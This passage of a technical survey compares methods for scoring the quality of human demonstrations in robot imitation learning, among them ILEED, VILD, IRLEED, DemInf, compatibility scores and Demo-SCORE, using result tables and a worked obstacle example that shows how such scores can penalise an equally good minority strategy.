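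ILEED does well when bad demonstrators actually act at random. In one simulated task with moving obstacles, one of ten demonstrators followed a trained policy 99% of the time and the other nine followed it only 1% of the time. ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for behavioral cloning. In another test, each of three demonstrators was skilled at one of three tasks and almost random at the others. ILEED scored 0.70, while the best demonstrator scored 0.44. A version with a single rating per person scored only 0.19, so letting ratings vary by state mattered.

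On the Square task from robomimic, Beliaev and colleagues compared ILEED with a recurrent cloning policy.

| Operators in the training data | Recurrent cloning | ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| Two Better | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| Two Okay | 45.3% | 53.3% |
| Two Worse | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| Better and Worse | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| All six | 78.0% | 78.0% |

ILEED was ahead by 7 or 8 percentage points when both operators had the same label, by 4 when it learned from Better and Worse operators together, and not at all with all six operators. If the gain came from discounting unskilled operators, one would expect it to be larger when skill levels were mixed. The larger sets also contain more data, which may leave less room for improvement, and each figure averages only three training runs. Still, the table is weak evidence that ILEED identified the skilled operators.

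The chess experiment gives better evidence of that. Beliaev and colleagues divided players into five groups by rating and fitted ILEED to their endgame moves, without giving it the ratings. The estimated expertise rose with each group, from 0.921 for the weakest to 0.933 for the strongest, although the top two differed by only 0.0001. Chess positions often allow several good moves, but because each group pooled many players, the test doesn't show whether one strong player with an unusual style would get a fair expertise estimate.

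Pan and colleagues later tested ILEED on data in which the bad actions came from a partly trained policy instead of random choice. With half the data optimal, ILEED scored 1,428 on the Ant robot, and plain cloning scored 1,342. ILEED beat cloning on only two of four robots and did worse on the others. Pan and colleagues attribute the mixed results partly to ILEED's dependence on a good description of the states and on wide coverage of them.

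### A right-hand specialist under ILEED

Beliaev and colleagues give an example in which one state has two equally good actions, both demonstrators choose each action half the time, and ILEED recovers both actions. But in real data, each demonstrator may always choose the same one, and the formula can treat them quite differently.

Suppose six people always go left, three always go right, and the task is a single choice among K actions. If everyone is an expert and the shared policy goes left two-thirds of the time, the nine choices have a probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, about 1 in 308. If the policy always goes left and the three who go right are acting at random, the probability is (1/K)³, which is 1 in 216 with six actions and 1 in 343 with seven. Maximum likelihood therefore rates those three as random if there are six actions or fewer, and rates all nine people as experts if there are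 seven or more. The ratings depend on the number of available actions, which has nothing to do with anyone's skill. More demonstrations from the same people would not change the threshold.

A longer task can protect the minority. Suppose there are four actions and nine further steps on which everyone agrees. With a single rating per person, treating the right-hand drivers as random would worsen the fit too much, so the best fit keeps both routes. If ratings can vary freely by state, the minority loses this protection, because the model can rate these drivers as experts everywhere except at the obstacle. Ratings that vary by state helped in the three-task experiment, but they could therefore harm a person with a minority strategy. Beliaev and colleagues used one rating per person in all their other experiments.

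The version for continuous actions gives specialists higher expertise estimates. If the shared policy has one Gaussian at −1 and another at +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the left-hand and right-hand drivers all get an expertise close to 1. The careless driver gets about 0.06, because the variance of the Gaussian at −1 must be 16 times as large to fit a heading 0.4 away. These estimates are right for the ten-demonstration example, but they depend on the policy having exactly two Gaussians. A third could be fitted at −0.6, and the careless driver would then count as an expert too.

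### VILD: skill as the size of the noise

VILD measures skill by the size of the noise that, as mentioned earlier, separates each person's actions from the intended optimal ones. To get the likelihood of an action u by demonstrator k, it averages over the optimal actions a that the person might have intended:

p(u | s, k) = ∫ π*(a | s) N(u; a, Cₖ) da.

Here N is a Gaussian centered on the intended action, and its covariance Cₖ is small for an expert and large for an amateur. Fitting this formula directly would be a form of behavioral cloning and suffer from compounding error, so VILD replaces π*(a | s) with exp(r(s, a)) and learns the reward r.

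Training alternates between four updates. The first trains a network to estimate the intended action behind each recorded action. The second fits each person's noise covariance to the differences between their recorded actions and the estimated intended ones. The third raises the reward of the intended actions relative to the learner's current actions, and the fourth uses reinforcement learning to improve the learner's policy under the new reward. Optionally, importance sampling draws the data for the reward update mostly from people with low estimated noise.

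In *VILD*, ten simulated demonstrators each added a different amount of noise to the same trained policy. The table gives average total rewards, including the best result among four methods that ignore differences in skill.

| Robot | VILD with importance sampling | VILD without it | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,559 | 1,848 | 1,244 |
| Ant | 3,719 | 1,426 | 1,417 |
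| Walker2d | 3,470 | 2,132 | 1,795 |
| Humanoid | 3,781 | 4,840 | 4,274 |

Most of the advantage came from concentrating on the demonstrators rated as skilled, except on Humanoid. VILD also ranked the ten demonstrators correctly, but it estimated the noise of the worst ones less accurately.

In the later conference version, *Variational Imitation Learning with Diverse-quality Demonstrations*, Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2020) also tested VILD when its noise model was wrong. In a simulated lunar lander, they created worse demonstrators by altering the trained policy's parameters instead of adding noise to its actions. VILD with importance sampling still learned a good policy and gave roughly correct ratings. It also did well on crowdsourced recordings of people moving a robot arm toward an object. On this task, though, InfoGAIL, which learns separate modes, matched VILD's final performance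 and learned faster when the researchers picked its best mode. They picked that mode using the true reward, which is not normally available, and InfoGAIL's performance fluctuated.

None of the simulated tests contained two equally good strategies. Tangkaratt and colleagues deliberately exclude that case in their 2019 paper. They distinguish "diverse" demonstrations, which come from experts with different but equally good policies, from "diverse-quality" ones, which come from a mixture of experts and amateurs. They argue that learning a separate mode for each kind of behavior suits the first case but not the second, because some modes would copy amateurs. Neither that approach nor estimating demonstrators' expertise is designed for a dataset with both kinds of variety.

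The formula can represent a right-hand specialist fairly, because all nine sound drivers can have low noise if the reward has peaks at −1 and +1. But in the experiments the learned policy was a single Gaussian, which cannot cover both peaks without also covering the obstacle. If the policy and the estimated intentions settle on −1, the careless driver's estimated variance is 0.4², or 0.16, and each right-hand driver's is 2², or 4. The method would then assign three faultless drivers 25 times the variance of the careless one.

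Importance sampling would amplify the error. If the left-hand drivers have a variance of 0.01, each keeps a 10% share in the reward update. The careless driver's share falls to about 1%, and each right-hand driver's to 0.04%. The reward would then contain almost no evidence that the right-hand route works, which would help keep the policy on the left.

### Separating bias from randomness

A right-hand specialist is not random at all, since the next choice is perfectly predictable. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, which appeared in its final form in 2025, can represent this. Its method, IRLEED, combines the personal deviation εᵢ from the shared reward r, mentioned earlier, with a precision βᵢ for each person. In a single state, the model is

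P(a | s, i) ∝ exp(βᵢ [r(s, a) + εᵢ(s, a)]).

A demonstrator who always goes right can have high precision and a deviation that favors going right. ILEED doesn't include such a deviation, so it can model a departure from the shared policy only as noise.

The extra term helped most when demonstrators were consistently wrong. In offline tests on a lunar lander with precise but biased simulated demonstrators, IRLEED's policy achieved 1.14 times the best demonstrator's return, compared with 0.85 times for ILEED. On the simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, both methods achieved 1.05 times the best demonstrator's return. With a mixture of simulated and human play in two Atari games, IRLEED improved on ILEED by 41% on average.

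All the deviations in the simulated tests were errors, however, and the formula doesn't determine which preferences are personal. If six people choose the left and three the right, the two sides might be equally good, or the left might be better and the three wrongly drawn to the right. IRLEED penalizes large deviations, partly to stop the model from explaining everything as personal taste. If everyone has the same precision and equally strong habits, the total squared deviation is smallest when the shared reward leans left by a third of the strength of those habits. The right-hand drivers' deviations are then twice as large as the left-hand drivers'. The right-hand drivers no longer look random, but they look more biased than the left-hand drivers, only because there are fewer of them.

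*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) replaces the single coefficient with one for each feature of the reward, since people may attend closely to one aspect of a task and neglect another. It also uses separate coefficients for people's first demonstrations and for those they give after the robot has drawn their attention to a neglected feature. In the obstacle example, a driver could have a high coefficient for keeping clear of the obstacle and a low one for the choice of side. A mistaken preference for the left would no longer lower the estimate of how carefully the person steers. A driver who doesn't mind which side to take would still look inattentive to that choice, but this is less harmful than a low coefficient for every feature.

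Pan and colleagues return to one number per person, but drop the assumption that bad actions are random. They apply Wu and colleagues' mixture of optimal and suboptimal data to each person separately. The two components are the same for everyone, and only the optimal share αᵢ, the person's expertise, differs:

pᵢ(s, a) = αᵢ p_opt(s, a) + (1 − αᵢ) p_sub(s, a).

A network learns to predict who produced each pair, since pairs typical of skilled people should mostly be good. The method converts those predictions into a confidence for each pair, sets αᵢ to the share of person i's pairs with a confidence above 0.5, and repeats. If the estimates for different people are nearly identical, it restarts from new random values.

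With six simulated demonstrators whose true expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the error in the estimates was below 0.004. When all six had an expertise between 0.05 and 0.15, the error rose to between 0.03 and 0.13, about as large as the expertise itself. The method relies on differences between demonstrators, and these six were too similar.

Two groups with different habits would provide the differences the method needs, but the labels would be wrong. If some people always go left and others always go right, the formula fits the data exactly only when one component contains the left-hand route and the other contains the right-hand route. An optimal component that contained both could not describe someone who uses only one. The expert who checks a few pairs can then swap the labels "optimal" and "suboptimal", but cannot label both routes "optimal". One group of experts would therefore get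 an expertise of 1 and the other 0. Pan and colleagues' experiments could not have produced this error, because they had only one optimal policy per robot.

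## Quality as consistency: predictable actions and agreement with other demonstrations

A faultless demonstration can still make training harder if it conflicts with the others. Some researchers therefore judge demonstrations by their consistency: how predictable the actions are in each state, or how closely one demonstration agrees with the rest. Measuring consistency doesn't require rewards, and some methods also work without labels or a record of who gave each demonstration. On this view, a low score for the three right-hand passes in the ten-demonstration example may be an acceptable tradeoff for a dataset that a policy can learn from reliably.

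### Why predictable actions are easier to copy

Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023) make the theoretical case for consistency in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*. They define a dataset's quality as the negative of distribution shift, the difference between the states that the demonstrator visits and those visited by a policy that a particular algorithm has learned from the data. Quality therefore depends on the learner as well as the data, which fits Mandlekar and colleagues' finding that the same Worse demonstrations harmed one network and helped another.

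Let π_E be the demonstrator's policy and π_A the learned one, and let ρ_E and ρ_A be the frequencies with which they visit each state over a task of H steps. Belkhale and colleagues prove that

D_KL(ρ_A, ρ_E) ≤ (1/H) Σₜ (H − t) Eₜ[D_KL(π_A(·|s), π_E(·|s))],

where t runs from 0 to H − 1 and Eₜ is an average over the states that the learned policy reaches at step t. They call the mismatch between the two policies' actions in a state the action divergence. As with compounding error, early mismatches count most. With 150 steps, a mismatch at the first step has 150 times the weight of an equal one at the last. If the action divergence is δ at every step, the bound is 75.5δ.

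The theorem alone doesn't favor consistent demonstrations, because a more flexible policy could also reduce the action divergence. Belkhale and colleagues reply that a dataset often contains only a few visits to each state. If the actions there vary a lot, a few samples are too little to learn from, however flexible the network is. They therefore recommend demonstrations that minimize the conditional action entropy,

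E_s[H(π_E(·|s))],

which measures how unpredictable the action remains once the state is known. (H here stands for entropy and not for the number of steps.) They count multimodal behavior itself as a source of suboptimality, alongside pauses and noise. This is a broader meaning of the word than a low return, since it covers cases in which every mode earns the maximum.

One of their experiments separates the effect of varied states from that of varied actions. They trained policies on demonstrations from a script that moved a point past an obstacle, with one of two kinds of random noise added. One disturbed the motion but left the demonstrator's choice of action alone. The other changed the actions, at levels that produced the same spread of states. With ten demonstrations and little disturbance during testing, the policies succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts after training with disturbed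 motion, and in 78% to 89% after training with noisy actions. Policies therefore did worse when the same variety of states came from inconsistent actions. However, the inconsistency in this test came from random noise, not from a second strategy.

In the obstacle example, minimizing entropy conflicts with keeping both routes. If each distinct heading counts as a separate action, the ten demonstrations have a conditional action entropy of 0.90, and removing the careless one lowers it to 0.64. The entropy reaches zero only when all the remaining headings are the same, which requires removing at least one good route. A dataset containing only the careless demonstration would also have zero entropy, so low entropy makes actions easy to copy but doesn't show that they are worth copying.

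The bound on distribution shift likewise measures how closely a policy matches the demonstrators, not how well it performs. A policy that always goes left would get a return of 10 every time, but its action divergence from the nine sound drivers is log 1.5, or 0.41, because it never goes right. The bound does reveal mode averaging, since a policy that outputs a heading of −0.36, which nobody demonstrated, has an infinite action divergence.

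### Action variance in the robomimic data

Entropy is hard to estimate when few states repeat, so Belkhale and colleagues measured action variance instead. For each recorded state-action pair, they grouped all pairs whose states lay within a small distance ε of that pair's state. They then took the squared difference between the pair's action and the group's average action, and averaged the result over the dataset. In the obstacle example, this gives the total variance of 0.806, about 98% of which comes from the choice of side.

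They applied the measure to two robomimic tasks.

| Task and group | Policy success | Action variance | Typical length (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, Proficient-Human | 58% | 0.073 | 150 |
| Square, Better | 36% | 0.062 | 190 |
| Square, Okay | 12% | 0.099 | 250 |
| Square, Worse | 2% | 0.061 | 350 |
| Can, Proficient-Human | 96% | 0.051 | 115 |
| Can, Better | 56% | 0.066 | 140 |
| Can, Okay | 40% | 0.079 | 180 |
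| Can, Worse | 22% | 0.063 | 300 |

Length ranks the groups correctly on both tasks, but action variance does not. On Square, the Worse demonstrations have both the lowest variance and the lowest success rate. As expected, the Okay demonstrations have higher variance and lower success than the Better ones on both tasks.

Belkhale and colleagues saw highly multimodal behavior in the Worse data, such as grasping different parts of the nut instead of its handle. They suspect that variance calculated one step at a time misses this. That is plausible because people heading for different parts of the nut soon reach different states, and their actions within each state may agree. But slow movement could also explain part of the low variance. If the Worse operators had moved at half the speed of the others, each action would have been half as large and its variance a quarter as large.

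If the explanation is right, low action variance does not show that a dataset contains only one strategy. It also does not establish whether the variety of grasps hurt the policy or some of the grasps were bad.

### DemInf: scoring by mutual information

The best-developed consistency score is DemInf, which Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*. It uses the mutual information between states and actions,

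I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S).

The second term is the conditional action entropy, H(A | S), which should be low. Hejna and colleagues adopt the argument from distribution shift and add that unpredictable actions may depend on things the robot cannot observe, such as an object that the demonstrator can see but the robot's cameras cannot. If Z is this hidden information, H(A | S) is at least I(A; Z | S), so when the conditional entropy is low, the actions can depend only a little on what the robot can't see.

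The first term, the entropy of actions over the whole dataset, should be high. Without this term, a demonstrator who did the same thing in every state would get the best possible score. Suppose a sign tells drivers which side to take, and it points left half the time. If everyone obeys, H(A) is 0.69 and H(A | S) is 0, so the mutual information is 0.69. If everyone always goes left, both terms are 0, and if everyone picks a side at random, both are 0.69, so the mutual information is 0 in either case.

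DemInf estimates how much each demonstration contributes to the mutual information, in five steps:

1. Two variational autoencoders, networks that compress an input to a few numbers from which they can reconstruct it, embed the states and the actions. For robomimic's recorded object positions, the embeddings have 12 numbers per state and 6 per action. On physical robots, the method embeds short chunks of 4 or 10 actions.
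2. For each state-action pair, the method finds the distance ρ to the pair's k-th nearest neighbor. The distance between two pairs is the larger of the distance between their states and the distance between their actions.
3. It counts how many other states lie within ρ of the pair's state, n_s, and how many other actions lie within ρ of its action, n_a. The pair's score is −ψ(n_s + 1) − ψ(n_a + 1), where ψ is the digamma function. For a whole number n ≥ 1, ψ(n + 1) equals 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n − 0.577, which is close to log n.
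4. It repeats the calculation in random batches of 1,024 pairs, going through the dataset four times, and averages the results for k = 5, 6 and 7.
5. It limits extreme values, averages the scores over all the steps of a demonstration, and discards the demonstrations with the lowest averages.

A state-action pair scores well if its k nearest neighbors are close in both state and action and few other pairs are close to it in only one of the two. If people act differently in similar states, the method has to search a larger radius to find k neighbors, which takes in more unrelated states and actions.

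Hejna and colleagues filter whole demonstrations rather than single steps because some necessary actions are hard to predict. In the Better operators' Square demonstrations, the score was highest as the arm moved freely and lowest around the grasp, since operators close the gripper at different moments. Filtering single steps might therefore delete many of the grasps.

### The obstacle example with two values of k

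All ten demonstrations share one state, so n_s is 9 for each and only the action count can change the ranking. The true mutual information is zero with a single state, so the example tests only how the estimator ranks the demonstrations.

With k = 5, each left-hand pass has five others at the same heading, so the radius ρ is 0, the count n_a is 5, and the action term is −ψ(6) = −1.71. The careless demonstration's nearest neighbors are the six left-hand passes, all 0.4 away, so its count is 6 and its term is −1.87. A right-hand pass has only two others at its own heading, so reaching a fifth neighbor requires a radius of 2. That radius includes all nine other demonstrations, so the count is 9 and the term is −2.25.

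With k = 2, the right-hand passes no longer need neighbors from elsewhere. Their radius is 0, their count is 2 and their term is −0.92, while the other scores stay the same.

| Demonstrations | Return | Action term, k = 2 | Action term, k = 5 | Average for k = 5, 6 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (left) | 10 | −1.71 | −1.71 | −1.94 |
| 1 (careless) | 7 | −1.87 | −1.87 | −2.00 |
| 3 (right) | 10 | −0.92 | −2.25 | −2.25 |

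The three right-hand demonstrations thus drop from first place to last because of the choice of k, which has nothing to do with how well anyone drove. The drop comes at k = 4, the first value at which a right-hand pass has left-hand passes among its neighbors. In general, a mode of identical actions is not penalized if it has more than k members, and among such modes the smaller ones score higher. A mode with too few members is penalized, as the right-hand one is here.

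The high score at k = 2 doesn't indicate quality either. Any three people who gave the same heading would score −0.92 if nobody else gave it, even if all three had scraped past the obstacle. The careless demonstration ranks below the left-hand ones at both k = 2 and k = 5 because nobody else made quite the same error.

Real datasets are much larger than ten demonstrations, but the relevant number is how many similar pairs a batch contains. With 300 demonstrations, a batch of 1,024 pairs holds three or four from each on average. A strategy that appears in 30 demonstrations supplies about 100 pairs, spread across the whole task. If the task had 20 clearly different stages, each would contain about five of these pairs, too few for k = 5. A strategy shared by half the demonstrators would be much safer. *Good in Bad (GiB)* reports that DemInf correctly picked out all the erroneous demonstrations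 in a balanced test with two valid grasps.

### Results and limits of DemInf

Hejna and colleagues first compared DemInf's ranking with experts' quality labels. It did at least as well as the alternatives on robomimic, although a method that scores progress toward the goal did nearly as well when the learner had exact object positions. On a physical task of loading a dish rack, DemInf matched a filter that used the labels directly. Half of the demonstrations for that task contained intentional faults, such as dropped objects or long detours, which were probably easier to detect than ordinary differences in skill.

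They then trained policies on the filtered data. With camera images as input, filtering improved on training with all the data by more than 10% on Can, and DemInf was the only method that gave any improvement on Square. These policies minimized squared error, so the gains may come partly from less mode averaging and do not show that the discarded demonstrations were bad.

The tests on physical robots used other kinds of policy, including a diffusion policy, but ran only 10 or 15 trials per method. Policies trained on the half of the data that DemInf ranked highest did better than those trained on a random half. But when the task was to put a pen in a cup, training on all the data worked slightly better than filtering, even though half of those demonstrations were deliberately poor. Hejna and colleagues suggest that policies needed more data to learn this harder task from images.

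The DemInf paper also describes several limits. A robot that stands still has very predictable actions, so a demonstration with long pauses can score well without making progress. The paper recommends removing pauses before scoring and checking that every demonstration completes the task, because DemInf assumes success and cannot detect failure. The estimate also treats state-action pairs as separate observations, although each action helps determine the next state.

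The scores also become outdated once filtering begins, because each removal changes the dataset. In the obstacle example with k = 2, removing two of the right-hand passes would lower the third one's action term from −0.92 to −2.02, below that of the careless demonstration. Recalculating the scores after each removal would fix this, but Hejna and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding.

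### Compatibility with an existing policy

A robot's owner may train a policy on one person's demonstrations and later add other people's. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) studies how well new demonstrations fit such a policy. In one example, a robot can pick up a nut by moving across the table and then down, or down and then across. The two ways are equally good, and people may choose between them without noticing, but a few demonstrations of the second can damage a policy trained on the first.

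Their compatibility score compares each new action a with the prediction π(s) of the existing policy:

M(s, a) = 1 − min((π(s) − a)² / λ, 1) if the state is familiar, and 1 if it is new.

The policy is a group of five networks, and a state counts as familiar if their predictions differ by less than a threshold η. The score therefore penalizes a demonstrated action for differing from the policy's only in familiar states, and accepts any action in unfamiliar ones. Setting λ and η requires an example of an incompatible demonstration.

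In the obstacle example, a policy trained on the six left-hand passes predicts −1. With λ = 0.4, the value Gandhi and colleagues used for the Square task, the careless demonstration gets a compatibility of 0.6 and each right-hand pass gets 0. The score depends on who demonstrated first, because if the right-hand drivers had come first, the policy would predict +1 and the left-hand passes would get 0 instead. Hejna and colleagues adapted the score to finished datasets by training the policy on all the data at once. Here that policy would predict −0.36, so the careless demonstration would look the most compatible of the ten.

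Gandhi and colleagues tested the score as a filter on data from several operators. On Square, a policy trained on 50 demonstrations by a proficient operator succeeded in 38.7% of attempts. Adding 50 demonstrations from the most compatible operator raised this to 54.3%, or 61.0% after filtering. Adding 50 from the least compatible operator lowered it to 27.3%, or 37.3% after filtering. Filtering was less effective in a task of putting a hammer in a drawer, where adding data from the least compatible operator cut success from 24.7% to 4.0% with or without filtering.

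More flexible policies did not solve the problem. When the least compatible operator's demonstrations were added to the training data, a policy that could represent two modes fell from 23.3% to 10.0% on Square, and a recurrent network fell from 30.7% to 10.7%. This supports the argument that a few conflicting demonstrations are hard to learn from, even for a policy that could represent both strategies.

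The main use of the score was to guide people while they demonstrated. Participants first watched five examples in the original operator's style. As they controlled the robot, an indicator showed green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. If more than 5% of a demonstration's actions had a compatibility of 0, the system rejected it and showed the person its worst segments beside a similar demonstration from the original data.

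| Task | Participants | Original policy | After unguided demonstrations | After filtering those | After guided demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round nut (simulated) | 16 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 9.7% | 15.7% |
| Hammer (simulated) | 4 | 24.7% | 20.8% | 22.0% | 31.8% |
| Fried egg onto a plate (physical) | 4 | 60% | 30% | not tested | 85% |

Unguided demonstrations made the policy worse on average in all three tasks, and guided ones made it better. Filtering the unguided demonstrations afterward helped very little, so the benefit came from changing how people demonstrated the tasks. In the hammer and egg tasks, everyone gave unguided demonstrations before guided ones, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. Practice cannot explain the smaller difference in the round-nut task, where different people took part in each condition.

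The egg task shows most clearly that compatibility is about style. The original operator tilted the pan forward, while some participants tilted it sideways. A policy trained on both moved sideways and forward and then failed. The original operator's demonstrations were longer, averaging 307 time steps compared with 264 for unguided participants. Guidance raised the participants' average to 278 because the compatibility score favored the slower style, which the policy had already been trained on.

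Gandhi and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the first dataset sets the right standard. If the first demonstrator pours cereal before milk, the system will steer everyone else toward doing the same, whatever they prefer. The researchers therefore studied only tasks where people don't mind which way the robot does them.

### Consistency within one person's demonstrations

In an earlier study with 27 participants, Sakr, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying demonstration quality for robot learning and generalization*, judged demonstrations by how well they performed on the learned task. Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Matters*, looked for a way to judge them before any training. They calculated ten measures of each movement:

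- the path length of the hand, of its rotation and of the joints
- the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the hand and of the joints
- the curvature of the path and the effort in the joints
- how freely the arm could move from its position and how far the joints were from their limits
- how early an observer could tell where the arm was going

For each person's set of demonstrations, they calculated the range of each measure, the largest value minus the smallest, rather than using the values themselves as scores. They then used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the sets into a consistent group with narrow ranges and an inconsistent group with wide ones. A long path could therefore count as good if the person's paths were all about the same length.

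In the first user study, 24 people guided a robot's arm by hand around a box to press buttons. In the second, 30 people guided an arm that carried a bottle under an obstacle. Sakr and colleagues trained a separate model on each set, using a method that fits Gaussian distributions to the movements and adapts them to new positions.

| Task and test | Consistent sets | Inconsistent sets |
|---|---|---|
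| Buttons, same positions | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Buttons, new positions | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Bottle, same positions | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Bottle, new positions | 0.81 | 0.49 |

The button figures are average success rates, and the bottle figures are average success scores that also penalize spilling. The differences are large, but they do not show that inconsistency caused the failures. Few sets were inconsistent. In the button study, inconsistent sets were more common on people's first attempts, when some participants were struggling to get the arm around the box, and they also had longer and jerkier movements. Inexperience could have caused both the variation and the poor results.

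The gap was smaller with a diffusion model on the bottle task, with scores of 0.84 for consistent sets and 0.70 for inconsistent ones in the same positions. In new positions, the scores were 0.26 and 0.22, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.066). The diffusion model probably scored low in new positions because it had very few demonstrations to learn from.

Sakr and colleagues also report that their measures predict 70% and 89% of task success in the two studies. These figures are the shares of variation that a regression explained in the data it was fitted to, not its accuracy for new people. The 89% is probably too optimistic, because the regression for the bottle task was fitted to 60 sets of demonstrations and had 54 candidate terms (nine ranges, their squares and their pairwise products). Path length and jerk had the strongest links with success in both studies. *An Efficient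 Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) later compared path length and average jerk with other scores on further datasets, and found that their relation to quality varied between tasks.

Because these ranges compare a person only with that person's own attempts, someone who always goes right is as consistent as someone who always goes left, however few people go right. This avoids the problem that DemInf and compatibility have with minority strategies. A person who alternated between two mirror-image routes could also look consistent, since the hand's path would have the same length, jerk and curvature on both sides. But if one good route were much longer than the other, alternating between them would widen the range of path lengths. A driver who scraped past the obstacle the same way every time would also count as consistent.

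Even when each person's demonstrations are consistent, pooling them across people can produce multimodal data. Some teams try to prevent this by instructing operators in advance. *TacMind*, a November 2026 benchmark for robots with a sense of touch, cites Sakr and colleagues in its advice on recording demonstrations, which recommends efficient, smooth movements and warns that large differences between trajectories make the right action ambiguous. Such instructions avoid discarding recorded demonstrations, but they leave the policy with fewer alternatives to learn.

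### How much variety helps

The best amount of consistency seems to depend on the learner and the task. In *Geometric Entropy*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much trajectory shapes vary after removing differences due to goal position and workspace size. Across several kinds of policy, success rose and then fell as variety increased. Luo and colleagues attribute the rise to greater robustness and the fall to ambiguity about which strategy to follow.

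The best level of variety was lower when there was more data, when the task was easier or when the policy had stronger prior knowledge. For a large pretrained robot model, more variety lowered success across almost the whole range, even though such a model might have been expected to cope best with several strategies. Perhaps it was already robust enough that more variety mainly made the demonstrations more ambiguous.

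Choosing demonstrations for their variety can produce a worse policy than choosing them at random. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted this measure and used it to select the 75 of the 300 Multi-Human demonstrations on Square that added most variety to the set. A diffusion policy trained on them succeeded in 41.7% of attempts, compared with 62.5% for a random 75 and 79.7% for all 300. But 51 of the selected demonstrations came from Worse operators and only two from Better ones, so a lack of skill may explain much of the poor result.

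The skill mix is not the whole explanation. Using another measure of variety, Xu and colleagues selected demonstrations by two procedures that happened to take the same number from each skill group, but the resulting policies succeeded in 47.0% and 58.0% of attempts.

The same study gives little support for filtering robomimic data. None of the selections Xu and colleagues tested, including those that favored short or smooth demonstrations, was significantly better than training on all the data, although a modest benefit remains possible. They did not test DemInf. Filtering helped more in Hejna and colleagues' robomimic tests, which may be partly because those tests used squared-error policies, which cannot represent several modes as Xu and colleagues' diffusion policies can.

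The usefulness of an agreement score also depends on what each demonstration is compared with. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, simulated a robot that picks up an object and carries it to a goal, and altered 40% of the demonstrations so that the gripper opened too early and dropped the object. A score based on agreement with the dataset's overall behavior ranked a sound demonstration above a faulty one 76% of the time, while a score based on distance to the most similar trajectories did so 86% of the time.

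The policies differed more than one would expect from these detection rates. Without filtering, the policy succeeded in 36.0% of attempts. Filtering by agreement with the whole dataset raised this only to 37.3%, while filtering by distance to the nearest neighbors raised it to 48.0% and perfect filtering to 62.7%. Bedi suggests that comparing each demonstration with the whole dataset dilutes the signal. Comparing it with near neighbors should also be fairer to a second strategy that has enough demonstrations, because each one then has to resemble only others that use the same strategy. Bedi could not test this because all the sound demonstrations came from a single scripted controller.

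## Quality as effect on the trained policy: rollouts and influence functions

A more direct way to judge a demonstration is to train a policy, run it, and work out whether the demonstration helped. The argument is that people collect demonstrations to get a working robot, so a demonstration matters only through what the robot learns from it. A strategy that is easy for a person may be unreliable for the robot. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* gives the example of picking up a spoon by the edge of its head, which worked for a person but is prone to slip when the robot tries it. In one of the paper's simulated tasks, some ways of holding a peg and its socket can put the robot's arms in front of the camera just when the parts have to meet.

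These faults show up when the policy runs. A record of success doesn't reveal them, because every demonstration succeeded, and people watching the recordings may not notice them either. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026) argues that the scores should also be judged by the policies they produce.

### Demo-SCORE: filtering by the robot's own failures

Demo-SCORE, the method in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, has four steps:

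1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations. It has to be able to represent several strategies, so the paper uses either a diffusion policy or ACT, a network that predicts chunks of actions.
2. Run copies of the policy saved at several points during training (checkpoints), and record which rollouts succeed.
3. For each checkpoint except the last, train a small classifier to predict from the robot's state whether the rollout succeeded. Keep the classifier that best predicts the outcomes of the last checkpoint's rollouts.
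4. Average the predicted probability of success over all the states in each demonstration. Keep the demonstrations that score above the classifier's average on its own training rollouts, and train the final policy on those.

The cross-validation in step 3 guards against a classifier that has overfit to one checkpoint. Without it, average success on the simulated Square task was 88.5%, compared with 94.4% for the full method.

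The simulated datasets deliberately mixed strategies. The Square datasets combined robomimic's Proficient-Human demonstrations with scripted ones that gripped the nut by its side or its corner, and the peg insertion datasets combined demonstrations from three scripts. All the demonstrations succeeded, and none had added noise. The table gives success rates averaged over the mixtures, with 100 rollouts from each of four checkpoints. The middle column is for a policy trained on every demonstration plus the successful rollouts.

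| Task | All demonstrations | With successful rollouts added | Demo-SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 88.2% | 94.4% |
| Peg insertion | 58.3% | 79.9% | 90.8% |

According to the paper's summary, the method improved on training with all the demonstrations by 15 to 35 percentage points. On four tasks with a physical two-armed robot, the gain was 15 to 40 points, measured over 30 trials per policy. On a fifth task, filling a cup with jellybeans, the rate of complete success rose from zero to 20%. On Square, 10 rollouts from each training checkpoint and 50 for validation were enough to reach 92.0% success.

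Demo-SCORE discarded between 16% and 67% of the Square demonstrations, depending on the mixture. It discarded 67% from a set of 200 human demonstrations and 400 scripted ones that gripped the nut's side. That is 400 demonstrations, the same as the number of scripted ones, although the paper doesn't list which were discarded. If they were the scripted ones, the method kept the less common strategy because the robot could carry it out more reliably. A score based on agreement with the majority would probably have kept the scripted demonstrations instead.

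The threshold is relative, however, so it can remove a strategy that is only slightly less reliable than another. Suppose a robot succeeds in 95% of its left-hand passes and 90% of its right-hand ones, and goes left twice as often, so its average success rate is 93.3%. A classifier that recognized the two routes perfectly would put every right-hand demonstration below the threshold, and the filter would remove them all.

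The robot might also do worse on the right just because it had half as many examples to learn from. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* lists both underrepresented and unreliable strategies as causes of failure. More demonstrations could fix an underrepresented strategy but not necessarily an unreliable one, and the filter treats them alike.

### CUPID: tracing an outcome back to a demonstration

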